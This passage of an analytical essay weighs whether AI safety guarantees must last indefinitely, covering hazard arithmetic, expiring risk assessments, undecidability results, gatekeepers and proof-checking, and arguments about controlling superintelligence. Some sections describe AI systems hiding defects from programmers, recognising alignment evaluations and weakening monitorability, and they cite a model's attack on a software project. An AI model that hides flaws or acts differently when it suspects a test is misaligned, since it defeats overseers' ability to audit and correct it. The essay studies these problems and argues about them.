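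The hazard may also fall because people learn more about the machine. Suppose there is an even chance that a machine has a hidden flaw. With the flaw, it has a 1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe each year, and without it the chance is zero. The hazard in the first year is 0.5 per cent. If 100 years pass without a catastrophe, the chance that the machine has the flaw falls to 27 per cent, and the hazard for the next year is about 0.27 per cent. People then have a 50 per cent chance of surviving indefinitely, whereas they would have none if the hazard stayed at 0.5 per cent. Most of the danger here depends on whether the machine is flawed, which the designers need to determine only once, provided that nothing about the machine or its situation changes.

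Another objection is that the argument counts the risk from a superintelligence but leaves out the other dangers it could reduce. Suppose pandemics, wars and other dangers pose a 0.1 per cent risk to human survival each year. A superintelligence halves that risk but adds one of 0.02 per cent a year. The total falls to 0.07 per cent, and the chance of surviving 1,000 years rises from 37 to 50 per cent. In that case, designers who refused to switch the machine on without a perfect guarantee would leave people in more danger. Nobody knows the real figures, though, and they could equally favour waiting.

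### Assurances that expire

In 2006 Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of MIRI's founders, asked for an extremely low cumulative chance of failure over a long series of self-modifications. An AI that can rewrite its own code may do so many times, with each version writing the next. If it makes a billion changes, each with an independent one-in-a-billion chance of corrupting its goals, the chance that at least one corrupts them is 63 per cent. To bring that down to 1 per cent, the AI would have to make each change 100 times safer.

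Yudkowsky thought proof might make this possible. Engineers were then proving computer chips correct by combining human insight with software, because neither could do the job alone. An AI might combine the abilities of both and apply them to its own code. If it proves that each new version keeps the goals of the last, the changes no longer fail independently, because every proof depends on the same axioms and checker. If there is a 1 per cent chance that these are unsound, and no other source of error, the total risk stays at 1 per cent however many changes the AI makes.

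The changes need not carry equal risks. If the first had a 1 per cent chance of failure, the second 0.1 per cent, the third 0.01 per cent and so on, the total risk would stay below 1.2 per cent. An AI might achieve something like this if it got better at checking its work. A company that trains a new model every few months also makes only a few dozen changes in a decade, not a billion, and can test each model before releasing it. But larger changes may make the tests of one model a poorer guide to the next.

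In *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2016), MIRI researchers Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues applied a similar standard to systems that learn. They call a method "unsatisfactory in the long term" if it depends on the system not knowing some discoverable fact or not thinking of some strategy. Such a method works only until the system learns the fact or thinks of the strategy.

They had in mind guarantees of the form "After a certain period, the system makes zero significant mistakes." One precedent is a 2008 framework called KWIK, short for "knows what it knows". A learner must either give an accurate answer or output "I don't know", which it may do only a limited number of times. A guarantee of zero significant mistakes after a certain period would be ideal in terms of hazards, because the risk of a serious mistake would fall to zero and stay there.

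Such guarantees depend on assumptions that can fail even if the system stays the same. Taylor and colleagues imagine an army that trains a program to tell enemy tanks from its own. The enemy finds out and starts disguising its tanks. Any guarantee that relied on new pictures resembling the training pictures then no longer holds.

In Arbital's *Scalable AI control*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano likewise says that people should not be satisfied with techniques that will eventually break down or need constant innovation to keep up. Training a machine on its user's approval is one such technique, because it works only while the user can judge the results.

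Christiano offers this as a way to choose research problems and says it is not a prediction. A car company's safety engineer doesn't stop work just because next year's model will surely include every sensible precaution. Christiano would also accept a technique that needed a fixed amount of work for each new system, but he wants to avoid techniques that depend on insights nobody has had yet. This is a weaker requirement than a guarantee that holds indefinitely.

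Assurances about present AI systems depend on limits that may not last. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concluded that the risk of the company's models acting on their own in ways that substantially contribute to a later catastrophe was "very low, but not fully negligible". METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, reported in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) that Anthropic argued this assessment also applied to future models within a specified scope.

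In August 2026 Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for security specialists, adds that the company kept its rating for automated research at "low", but with noticeably less confidence. Models now score too well on the company's best tests of their ability to automate research for the results to be very informative.

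Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) judged the misalignment claim for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but their main reason was the models' limited capabilities, not the strength of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". The review was fairly lightweight and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto publication, but it removed nothing, and METR did not change its conclusions.

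Limited capability is a good reason to believe that a machine is safe today, but Taylor and colleagues warned about reasons of this kind because they disappear as machines improve. Kinniment and colleagues add that the capabilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure, so evaluators may not notice when this reason stops applying. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which drew on much more private information, agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the early warning threshold. Anthropic acknowledges, as a limitation of its own case, that capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models get larger.

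The researcher Ajeya Cotra thinks it is hard to put a confident limit on the risk even for the next few months. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) says there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to undermine human control. Companies report scores on alignment tests, but training may have taught the models only to do well on those tests.

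All this supports the premise that assurances expire, but it doesn't settle whether designers need one that never expires. A food company deals with milk going off by printing a date on the bottle and delivering more. Designers could similarly set a time limit on each assurance and replace it when it expires, but only if someone can tell when it has expired and a new one is available.

### When correction stops working

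People can correct a machine only if they find out that something is wrong. AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* divides the work of finding out into auditing models before deployment, monitoring them during use and investigating incidents afterwards. A capable machine may have a reason to interfere with all three. Taylor and colleagues point out that if a system knows its programmers would repair a defect in its objective, it has an incentive to hide the defect. The council's machine might resist a new proxy for the same reason.

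Models that suspect they are being tested could make audits much less informative. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) says that developers "cannot yet guarantee" that AI agents will always behave as intended. When the institute tested a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2, the model considered in 96 per cent of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

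Suppose, pessimistically, that evaluators learn nothing from a model's behaviour when it suspects a test. If it passes 1,000 tests but suspects 960 of them, only 40 passes are informative. The evaluators can then say with 95 per cent confidence only that the model fails less than about 7 per cent of the time. If all 1,000 passes were informative, that bound would be 0.3 per cent.

The real situation is probably better than this, because a model that wonders whether it is in a test may still behave as it would anywhere else. Anthropic tried to measure how much the suspicion matters by examining the model's internal workings. It judged that awareness of being tested shaped a choice in 43 per cent of its audit transcripts, compared with 32 to 36 per cent for three recent models. But *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) criticises the company for saying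 little or nothing about whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

Monitoring during use also has problems. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), the technical paper behind the institute's post, reports that many of the properties that let people catch an AI agent doing something undesirable are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

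These trends make correction harder, but far from impossible. Researchers found them with tools that still work, including some that detect a model's suspicion from its internal workings. After Mythos 5's attack on the software project, people could still examine the model, replay what happened and change the test conditions.

The premise is also only that people *may* lose the ability to correct the machines. If that is the danger, designers could try to guarantee that people keep this ability. This might be easier than guaranteeing that nothing will ever go wrong, much as it is easier to build a car with reliable brakes than one that never needs them. It is still a hard problem if the machine is clever enough to persuade people not to correct it.

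### Carlsmith's smaller aim

Carlsmith rejects the idea that people must settle the whole future before they can be said to have solved the alignment problem. His own definition, which asks only for safe use of a superintelligence's main abilities, is weaker than five other standards he describes:

- **Safety at all scales.** People are in a position to build even the most powerful AI agents possible, and to use them safely.
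- **Fully competitive safety.** They can do this while keeping up with rivals who take hardly any precautions, so safety must cost almost nothing in time or money.
- **Permanent safety.** People are secure from loss of control for all future time.
- **Near-term safety.** No loss of control happens in roughly the first few decades after the first superintelligences.
- **Complete alignment.** The AI's goals are exactly right, as the older argument about specifying them required.

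A guarantee with no end date aims at permanent safety. People could instead demand near-term safety or safety at all scales. A country might have near-term safety for 30 years and then lose it. It might also be permanently safe without being safe at all scales, if everybody agreed never to build anything stronger than the first superintelligence.

Carlsmith mainly argues that if people can get safe help from the first superintelligence, it should work on the safety of the next. People today are badly placed to foresee every danger of machines far more capable than the first. The first superintelligence may report that it can't find a safe way to go further, which would be bad news, but people working alone would hardly have done better.

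Carlsmith most wants help with the transition to advanced AI itself. A safe superintelligence could help people design the next generation, deal with reckless rivals, improve cooperation between governments and make wise decisions about what to do next. He thinks AIs somewhat below superintelligence might provide much of this help. On his view, the first designers need only leave their successors in a better position than their own.

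He also objects morally to seeking permanent safety, which he describes as trying to "grip too hard", because it would mean controlling the future too much. Some ways of making the world stable rely on heavy top-down control, and he finds these frightening in their own right.

This objection uses the first premise to argue against the conclusion. Suppose people today build a system that enforces their safety rules forever and that nobody can switch off. If the rules contain a mistake, later people can't correct it. Anyone who worries about irreversible errors should therefore worry about irreversible safeguards too. A defender can reply that a permanent guarantee doesn't require a permanent enforcer, since a mathematical proof doesn't control anyone. The proof itself doesn't, but if safety has to last even when later people want to remove the safeguards, something will have to stop them.

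Carlsmith acknowledges that someone could solve the problem in his sense when a rogue AI was already loose, or when reckless rivals already had most of the power, and that everybody could still lose control soon afterwards. He requires safety methods to be practical enough to use under the competition that people actually face, but only until someone solves the problem. His aim also depends on the first superintelligence helping honestly, because people would be asking it to design the next machine and couldn't trust its advice if it had a hidden purpose. He accepts that the AIs must be suitably motivated to keep future systems safe and useful. So his aim still requires a strong assurance, but at one step instead of at every step at once.

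### Safety as work without an end

Großmann, a researcher at the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, denies that anyone can solve alignment once and for all. Großmann argues that nobody can define a fixed target, that nobody can guarantee that a complex system will hit the target in every situation it might face, and that hitting it wouldn't be enough anyway. Großmann is arguing partly against MIRI's position that people should stop developing AI until they have solved the alignment problem, which Großmann takes to imply that development could then safely resume.

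The trouble with a fixed target is clearest in Großmann's example of an AI that helps a drug company adjust how certain proteins bind to each other. As far as anyone knows, this is harmless. Later, a new disease appears that relies on a closely related binding process, and the same help could now let someone make the disease worse. Even if the AI's designers had guaranteed forever that it would perform only the tasks on an approved list, it would become dangerous without changing or breaking that guarantee.

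People's values change too, and AI systems may help change them. If people spend years working with AI agents that make decisions for them, they may come to accept decisions they would once have rejected. Großmann calls this performative target shift. A system could therefore satisfy its users' values every year partly because it had changed those values.

The claim that alignment isn't sufficient rests on interactions between systems and the world around them. Großmann cites research on police forces that send officers wherever software predicts crime. Officers find more crime where there are more officers, so the software sends even more there, and this cycle can keep escalating even if the police accurately record what they see. In another example, hackers give up on a target because it runs on unfamiliar software. An AI that explains the software, reads some logs and adapts some code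 has done nothing forbidden, but together these tasks may make the attack possible.

Großmann concludes that people should treat safety as ongoing work, which includes monitoring AI's effects on society, reconsidering which uses to restrict, holding those who deploy AI agents accountable and making institutions more resilient. A one-time certificate can't replace this work, and waiting for a complete solution might delay it.

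These are good reasons to doubt that today's designers could write one specification that would remain right forever, but they are a weaker reply to the hazard calculation. Großmann answers the suggestion that approximate alignment might be good enough by saying that rare failures can spread and accumulate. That applies to a society that monitors its AI systems as much as to one that doesn't. If constant effort keeps the hazard at 0.1 per cent a year, people still have only a 37 per cent chance of lasting 1,000 years. The effort would have to keep improving so that the hazard kept falling, and Großmann gives no reason to think that monitoring and resilience would reduce failures quickly enough.

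The examples also mostly involve serious harm that people survive. A police force can notice that its software has gone wrong and stop using it. Großmann replies that in a complex society nobody can identify all the catastrophic risks in advance, because small changes may grow in ways that are hard to foresee. This may be right, but if people can't foresee a catastrophe, they may also fail to notice it in time to adapt.

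### If later agents can renew the guarantee

Suppose designers guarantee a machine's safety for ten years. Before the ten years are up, the people and AIs at that time examine the machine again, using what they have learned since. They then renew the guarantee, tighten it, or switch the machine off.

Catastrophes are still irreversible under this arrangement, and the machines may still run forever. The hazard calculation also still applies. Suppose that in the first decade there is a 1 per cent chance that either a catastrophe happens or people lose the ability to renew. If later generations keep the risk at 1 per cent per decade, the chain has a 37 per cent chance of lasting 1,000 years. If they halve the risk every decade, it has about a 98 per cent chance of lasting forever. So the later agents have to become wiser, or at least safer, faster than the machines become more dangerous, rather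 than just being as wise as the first designers.

People have a chance of surviving forever only if the whole series of hazards has a finite sum, but the first designers control only the beginning of that series. They can't ensure that later generations will be careful, so responsibility for later hazards falls to those generations. Similarly, the fact that assurances expire is a reason to renew them. It supports the demand for an endless guarantee only if people can't produce new assurances as fast as the old ones lapse.

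At present they might struggle. METR's reviews concerned Anthropic's models as of July 2026, but it published them on 20 October and 5 November. By 12 November, people were discussing Anthropic's test results for the newer Claude Mythos 5.2. An assurance that arrives more than three months late can still be useful, but someone who needed it before the next model went into use would have had to delay that model or use it without the assurance. Companies could fix this by giving evaluators earlier access or by slowing down.

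Renewal most directly contradicts the premise about correction. People can renew a guarantee only while they can still discover faults and act on them. If they lose that ability in the third year of a ten-year guarantee, it in effect becomes a permanent commitment, even though the people who made it had good reason to be confident for only ten years.

AIs may do much of the renewing, which makes it hard to rely on the renewers being "wiser". An AI might be much better than people at finding faults in code but share the flaw it is supposed to find. It would then approve a successor with the same flaw, which would approve the next, and the certificates would be consistent but add no safety. Using different kinds of AI, or people with independent tools, could reduce this danger if they didn't all make the same mistake.

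The argument therefore supports a smaller demand on designers than an indefinite guarantee. They need an assurance that lasts until somebody can replace it, with time to spare for delays. They also need a strong assurance that the people who come next will be able to judge the machine for themselves and switch it off if they don't like what they find. The original argument still applies to designers who can't provide this, because they would be making a decision for all future time, and a ten-year guarantee would not be enough to justify it.

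## Whether an indefinite guarantee can be had

The proof about the water tank has no end date. The level will stay at 8 or below for as long as the inflow and the valve behave as the engineers assumed. So guarantees without a time limit exist, but whether anyone could give one for a machine more capable than people is a separate question. Some writers argue that nobody ever could, based on the theory of computation, the gap in intelligence between people and such a machine, evolution, and the way values change.

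### A program that does harm when it finishes

Some programs stop and others run forever. In the 1930s Turing proved that no program can determine which will happen for every program and input. Suppose a program D could. Someone could then write a program G that runs D on G's own code, then stops if D predicts that G will run forever and runs forever if D predicts that G will stop. D would be wrong about G either way, so D cannot exist. Determining whether a program will stop is called the halting problem, and computer scientists call it undecidable.

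Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016), in *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, turned this into a result about harm. Their program HaltHarm takes any computation and does the following:

1. It runs the computation, cut off from the outside world.
2. If the computation finishes, it harms people.

HaltHarm does harm exactly when the computation stops. If a checker could tell whether any given program would harm people, running it on HaltHarm would solve the halting problem. No program can solve the halting problem, so no such checker exists.

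Rice's theorem, which they also use, is more general. It applies to any property of what programs do, as opposed to how their code is written, that some programs have and others lack. No program can correctly determine, for every program, whether it has such a property. "Harms people" and "prints the word hello" are both examples. Alfonseca and colleagues add "displays superintelligence", and infer that people might not even know when a superintelligence had arrived.

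They conclude that nobody can contain a superintelligence, because it could run any program and would take the state of the world as its input. This goes further than the theorem, which rules out only a checker that is right about every program. Designers need to be right about just one program of their choosing. The tank's controller is easy to prove safe even if its engineers wrote it in a language that can express any computation. Großmann, who is otherwise pessimistic about solving alignment, accepts that these worst-case results don't make every restricted system hard to verify.

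Alfonseca and colleagues give an example that has since become evidence for this reply. A busy beaver is the program of a given size that writes the most symbols before it stops. Among very simple machines with five internal states, the record holder since 1989 runs for 47,176,870 steps before stopping. In 2016, researchers believed that about 40 five-state machines would run forever but couldn't prove it. In 2024 an online collaboration, the Busy Beaver Challenge, settled all of them with a computer-checked proof. People have now determined whether each five-state machine stops, even though no single method can do this for machines of every size.

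Their definition of containment is also demanding, because it requires a control strategy that both blocks the machine when there is reason to predict harm and lets it act otherwise. A strategy that blocks everything it can't show to be harmless doesn't meet this definition, since it may also block harmless actions, but it still protects people. Moon and Varshney take this approach in their proof about PocketFlow, and the proof holds whatever program the AI is.

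### What a gatekeeper can promise

In *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, Pérez-Acle (2026) works out how much such a strategy can achieve. An AI writes programs, and a gatekeeper decides from the code whether each may run. The gatekeeper must support every verdict with evidence that a machine can check in finite time.

Suppose a program must never open a certain safe. If a program breaks this rule, anyone who knows the step at which it does so can check by running it for that long. But if a program obeys the rule, there may be no evidence that it always will. One of Pérez-Acle's programs goes through the even numbers from 4 upwards and opens the safe if it finds one that isn't the sum of two primes. It obeys the rule only if Goldbach's conjecture, an open problem, is true. There is no counterexample below 4 × 10¹⁸, so the program would pass any test that anyone could run,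 but nobody can certify that it will never open the safe.

Other rules are even harder to check, such as a rule that every customer must eventually get an answer. There may be no evidence that it has been kept or broken, because a customer who is still waiting might get an answer tomorrow, and answering one customer doesn't show that the next will get an answer.

Pérez-Acle also shows how to build a safe program that a given set of rules will fail to certify. The program searches for a valid certificate of its own safety and opens the safe if it finds one. If the rules never certify an unsafe program, no such certificate exists, so the program searches forever and the safe stays shut.

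Little is lost if the gatekeeper turns that program away. It can misjudge some programs as long as it has a checkable list that includes every program it must admit and none that it must refuse. Pérez-Acle's simulations, which included 2.2 million random programs, suggest that the difficulty comes from programs built to cause it rather than from typical ones. A superintelligence might well write the difficult kind, but the gatekeeper can require a proof with each program and refuse any without one. People would lose the benefits of some safe programs, but no program that breaks the rule would be let in.

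Yampolskiy quotes a warning that Löb's theorem, a result in logic, may prevent a self-improving AI from proving that its successors are safe. Suppose an AI acts only on what it can prove from certain axioms, and is designing a successor that works the same way. To approve the successor, the AI would have to prove that whatever follows from those axioms is true. Löb's theorem implies that a consistent system can't prove this about itself in general. The AI could approve a successor with weaker axioms, but then each generation could prove less than the one before. Engineers could avoid this by using one fixed checker, separate from the AIs, to check every generation's proofs. People would have to accept the checker's axioms without proof, as mathematicians already do with their own.

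### Finite machines

Real computers have limited memory, so in principle running a program until it stops or repeats an earlier state will always show what it does. In practice this can take far too long, because a machine with only 300 bits of memory has more possible states than the observable universe has atoms. A time limit on programs helps, but Pérez-Acle proves that for some programs, a checker that is always right must do about as much work as running them for the whole time allowed.

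Yao (2025), in *The Alignment Trap*, finds a similar barrier in complexity theory, which studies how the work needed to solve a problem grows with its size. For example, a policy could read values for the 100 true-or-false variables in a logical formula, act safely if they make the formula true, and do harm if they make it false. This policy is perfectly safe only if the formula is true for all 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) combinations of values. Checking policies like this is a coNP-complete problem. One bad combination is enough to prove a policy unsafe, but no known method can quickly confirm in every case that a policy is safe. Yao shows that the problem stays this hard if people tolerate a tiny error rate, provided that it is below the smallest nonzero rate the policy could have.

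Engineers verify computer chips even though the general problem of checking circuits is just as hard, because the chips they design are not the worst cases. Yao replies that we should consider the worst case for advanced AI, since a capable machine will search for situations in which its safeguards fail. But this confuses worst-case situations with worst-case code. A machine that seeks out unusual situations doesn't make its own code hard to check, and its designers can choose code that is easy to check. The reply works better if an adversary builds the system. In one of Yao's examples, a secret cryptographic key triggers the harmful behaviour, so finding that behaviour is as hard as breaking the encryption.

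Yao also argues that safe policies have measure zero, meaning that if someone picked the numbers in a neural network at random, the chance of getting a safe one would be zero. The proof assumes that for every safe network, some small change to its numbers would make it unsafe. This assumption fails in simple cases. Suppose a network multiplies its input, which lies between 0 and 1, by 1 and then subtracts 5, and it does harm only if the result is above zero. The result is never higher than −4, and changing both numbers by as much as 1 can raise it only to −2, so all the settings in that range are safe. In Yao's own experiment, 186 of 50,000 random policies (0.372 per cent) met the safety threshold. Safe policies were rare in that experiment, but training doesn't pick policies at random.

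*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) combines the two kinds of limit. It proves that no general procedure for certifying very expressive systems can be infallible (never wrong), complete (able to certify every safe system) and tractable (fast enough to use) all at once. A gatekeeper who refuses any system without a proof gives up completeness but can keep the other two.

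### Building from parts that always stop

*On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) draws advice for AI designers from Rice's theorem. It imagines a judge program that reads an AI's input and output and returns true or false. It then proves that no program can decide, for an arbitrary AI, whether the judge would approve its output on every input.

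Melo and colleagues call this question "inner alignment", and use "outer alignment" for the task of writing a judge that captures human values. Hubinger uses both terms differently. A table of stored answers with one bad entry is inner misaligned in their sense, but in Hubinger's sense it has no inner alignment problem, because it has no goal. Their theorem is therefore about behaviour, and leaves open whether engineers could discover a system's goal.

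Melo and colleagues stress the word "arbitrary". They propose starting with a few parts that engineers have proved safe and combining them only in ways that preserve safety. This can produce infinitely many systems, all proved safe, much as the tank proof covers infinitely many steps by checking one.

Ordinary neural networks are a promising place to begin because each layer does a fixed amount of arithmetic, so the network always finishes. In principle, engineers could then test every input. But even for an input of only eight characters, or 64 bits, this would take about 585 years at a billion tests a second. It takes far less computation to run the judge on each output as the AI produces it, and replace anything the judge rejects with a harmless default. The combined system then always satisfies the judge, however its designers trained the AI.

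AI agents complicate this because they run a language model in a loop, which might never end. A judge that looks at one output at a time may also approve every step of a harmful plan. Melo and colleagues suggest adding a counter that forces the whole agent into a final state after a fixed number of steps. They add that this makes it possible to check alignment but doesn't align the agent.

Even a machine that has to stop might be given an indefinite guarantee, because people could keep restarting it with the same guarantee for each run. But files, money and changes to the outside world would carry over from one run to the next, so designers would need an invariant for those as well.

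### Whether the less intelligent can keep control

Yampolskiy argues that people "can't permanently control more intelligent agents", because no safe design for a superintelligence exists. He offers several short proofs, but they establish much less.

In one argument, somebody gives an AI the order "Disobey!" The AI fails to follow an order whatever it does, because obeying this one means disobeying. So no machine can obey every possible order. But a self-driving car that ignored this order and followed all the others would still give its passengers every kind of control they could use.

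Another argument is that people can't predict every decision of a superintelligence. Yampolskiy reasons that anyone who could would be able to make the same decisions and would be just as intelligent, which contradicts the definition of superintelligence. He accepts that people may still make statistical predictions that are better than chance. The argument rules out predicting everything the machine will do, but for safety, people need to predict only that it won't do certain things. A novice can't predict a chess program's next move but can be sure that it will never move a bishop sideways, because the program can make only legal moves.

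He also cites results from other fields, including Roger Conant and Ross Ashby's result that any regulator that is as successful and as simple as possible must be a model of the system it regulates. Yampolskiy infers that people couldn't regulate a superintelligence because they couldn't model it. But people may not need the best possible regulator. The tank's valve, for example, keeps the level at 8 or below without any model of the weather, as long as the inflow stays within a limit.

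The wider thesis is an inference. Yampolskiy writes that there "seems to be no evidence" that a less intelligent agent can control a more intelligent one indefinitely. He argues that whatever controls a superintelligence would have to be at least as intelligent, so people would first need to control an even more capable machine, and so on without end. This is persuasive for a guard who has to foresee every trick a prisoner might try, but it doesn't hold for checking proofs, since a few hundred lines of code can reject a false proof however clever its author is. The dispute is over how much of controlling a superintelligence could be made to resemble checking proofs. Yampolskiy gives good reasons to think that much of it couldn't, such as the lack of a complete model of the world, but they don't prove that no safe design exists.

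Yampolskiy puts the burden of proof on those who say the control problem can be solved. He also quotes Yudkowsky's objection that calling safe AI impossible is a claim about every possible mind, which a single counterexample would refute. I think both are right, and that the burden falls both on anyone who wants to switch on a superintelligence and on anyone who says no safe one could exist. *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence*, the journal version of the paper, claims more cautiously in its abstract that advanced AI "cannot be fully controlled", which leaves room for a great deal of control.

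In 2024 Yampolskiy compared the problem to perpetual motion. Software that keeps rewriting itself, he said, would need a "perpetual safety device" to ensure that each new version was as safe as the last. The essay *designing for perpetual control*, which quotes this remark, adds that a learning machine would gradually lose its tendency to run as its makers intended, just as a moving machine loses energy to its surroundings.

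The comparison has a weakness, because a perpetual motion machine has to do work without outside energy, whereas a control system can use outside power, spare parts and repairs. Suppose one bit of a machine's safety code has a 1 in 1,000 chance of flipping each day. If engineers keep three copies and reset them all to the majority value every night, the daily chance of losing the bit is about 3 in a million. With five copies, it is about 1 in 100 million. This assumes that copies fail independently, but it requires no disputed physics. By adding copies over the years, the engineers could make the sum of all future risks finite.

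Copies protect the code from decay, but they don't show whether it still suits the world it runs in. The essay is more concerned with the risk that it doesn't. It concedes that no machine would literally run forever, but argues that the longer people need one to stay safe, the more their task resembles perpetual control.

### Machines with needs of their own

The essay belongs to a larger argument by Remmelt Ellen and the systems theorist Forrest Landry. It concerns machinery that maintains itself and makes its own parts without human help, and it goes roughly like this:

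1. Such machinery keeps changing as it learns and as new parts replace old ones.
2. Changes that help parts to survive and multiply become more common, whether or not anyone intended them.
3. The conditions that suit machines would kill people. Factories use extreme heat and toxic chemicals, and computers don't need oxygen.
4. No control system can detect and correct all the effects that the machinery has on the world.

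The planet will therefore drift towards conditions in which people can't live. Ellen and Landry call this substrate-needs convergence. It can happen without any machine wanting people dead, just as dinosaurs evolved feathers without intending to. A good objective would only delay the outcome, because selection would eventually erode the objective.

The argument is right that purposes aren't the only thing that shapes a population over a long time, but correction can outweigh selection. Suppose a harmful variant of some part multiplies 1 per cent faster than the rest in each generation. After 1,000 generations, its ratio to the rest will be about 21,000 times what it was at the start. If inspectors remove 2 per cent of the harmful parts in each generation, that ratio will instead fall to about one 28,000th of its starting value. The outcome depends on whether correction works faster than selection.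 Ellen and Landry think it can't for such complex machinery, since inspectors would have to recognize every new kind of harm, including effects spread across the whole environment. They may be right, but the fourth premise doesn't establish this, because correction can be enough without being complete.

One critic objected that a tendency isn't a logical necessity. The critic argued that machines could move elsewhere in the solar system, and that societies sometimes resist a material incentive for many generations, as Hindus in India have done by not eating cows. Ellen replied that some machines would stay even if most left, and that a few might be enough to make the planet uninhabitable.

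A commenter on *designing for perpetual control* pointed out that humanity also keeps learning and changing, so the same reasoning would apply to people. The commenter agreed that people couldn't control machines much more intelligent than themselves for long, and looked for protections that the machines would have their own reasons to keep. No AI could be sure of always being among the strongest, so long-lived AIs might want rights for every individual, including people, whatever its nature or abilities. The commenter admitted that this works only if such AIs hold a good share of the power.

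In reply, the essay's author argued that the machines would meet their own needs first, and that people would die out before the machines attended to human needs. The commenter also hoped that people might merge with AI, but the author expected the human parts to perform worse and gradually disappear. Neither offered evidence about how fast any of this would happen, and the order of events depends on that.

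Even if the argument is sound, it applies only to machinery that no longer needs people. It gives people a reason not to let machines run the whole supply chain from mines to chip factories, but it doesn't rule out a lasting guarantee for a machine that depends on people for its parts.

### Values that people fix once

Designers might keep a machine faithful to its specification forever and still find that the specification had become wrong. Spizzirri (2026), in *The Specification Trap*, gives three reasons to expect this of any fixed description of human values:

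- Facts about what people choose don't settle what they ought to choose. Somebody who prefers one answer to another may be acting on principle or on a whim, or may have misunderstood the question.
- Some values have no common measure. An instruction to be both helpful and harmless names a conflict and doesn't resolve it.
- A capable AI changes the world that its values were written for, and the words themselves may come to mean something different.

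The third reason bears most directly on guarantees. Suppose designers require an AI to get people's consent before it does anything important, and they write the rule so that a user's yes counts as consent. Years later, the AI has learned that trusting users are easier to help and has become a trusted companion, so users agree to things they would once have refused. The AI has followed the rule as written, but users' approval no longer protects what the rule was meant to protect.

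Spizzirri thinks that updating the rules is the right direction, but that present methods only replace one fixed target with a newer one, which immediately starts to go out of date. In Spizzirri's view, the trap is closure, the point at which a specification stops responding to the process it governs. Spizzirri would prefer an AI whose values keep developing through its interactions with people, but accepts that nobody knows whether this can be done.

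Such openness would make an indefinite guarantee harder to state. If everything about an AI's values may change, an invariant has nothing to preserve. Designers could fix only the procedure for changing those values, for example by guaranteeing that people can always inspect the AI and reject a change. Spizzirri expects a fixed procedure to have similar problems, because people disagree about procedures too. The consent example also suggests how a person's approval of a change could lose its value.

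The argument is strongest against a specification that tries to capture everything people value, and weaker against narrow prohibitions. People who disagree deeply about liberty and equality can agree that a DNA synthesizer shouldn't make smallpox, and this rule will probably still make sense in a century. Spizzirri accepts that fixed specifications are often adequate for limited tools under outside supervision, and doesn't claim to have proved that every fixed specification must fail.

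Yao makes a bolder claim, that perfectly safe machine learning is logically impossible. He calls his argument the Enumeration Paradox. People use machine learning because they can't list all the rules for acting well in the world, yet he argues that to make the result safe, they would have to supply examples covering every rule, which would require the list. But people teach children to recognize dogs without being able to list every kind of dog, and machine learning is designed to learn from incomplete examples. The paradox does show why good examples alone can't provide a guarantee, because they don't ensure that the system will treat the next case correctly. Yao calculates that a system would typically need millions of independent samples to see even one example of a one-in-a-million disaster.

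Finding out what people want may also take too much communication. *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (2025) models people and AIs as agents who communicate until they agree closely enough about every task. They can reach agreement with a probability as close to 1 as they like. But the communication needed can grow exponentially with the number of tasks and the number of agents, so the paper suggests that it may be impractical to align AI with high confidence on complex tasks. This is another reason to prefer guarantees about a few harms to guarantees about everything people value.

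### When proofs become cheap

Engineers can already verify software that has a narrow job and a clear boundary, such as the core of an operating system, a train scheduler or the program that filters an agent's actions. They have had to be selective, partly because proofs took so much expert labour, but the labour required is falling quickly. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Anthropic, November 2026) describes how dozens of AI agents, working under one researcher, wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. Mathematicians had known a proof since the 1990s, so the agents' achievement was to put an enormous argument into a form a computer could check. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, by contrast, was new.

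These results change which programs people can certify, although the halting problem remains unsolvable. The Riemann hypothesis has an equivalent form that a program can test one whole number at a time. Such a program could be written to open Pérez-Acle's safe if it ever found a counterexample. No gatekeeper could have certified that program in October 2026, but anyone could have by December, because a proof that there are no counterexamples is also a proof that the program will never open the safe.

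Proofs that are easy to produce also make Melo and colleagues' plan more practical. AI agents could build a large stock of verified parts without anyone having to trust the agents or read what they had written. A checker can process all 17 million lines of the Riemann proof, and people would have to read only the statement that the proof establishes.

But a statement can be proved only if it is true. If a trained network would do something terrible on one input in a trillion, no number of agents can prove that it wouldn't. They might find the bad input, which would be useful, but the engineers would then have to change the network or put a verified filter around it. For large trained systems, making proofs easier to produce will probably help more with verifying the filters and surrounding software than with verifying the networks themselves.

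The statement being proved also has to be the right one. Fermat's Last Theorem is that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2. Mathematicians agree about what it means, and nothing in the physical world can make it false. A statement that an AI will never cause a catastrophe needs a definition of catastrophe and a model of how the AI's actions affect the world, and a checker can't verify that either is correct. Most of the game models that language models wrote didn't match the reference, although nearly all had passed the mechanical checks.

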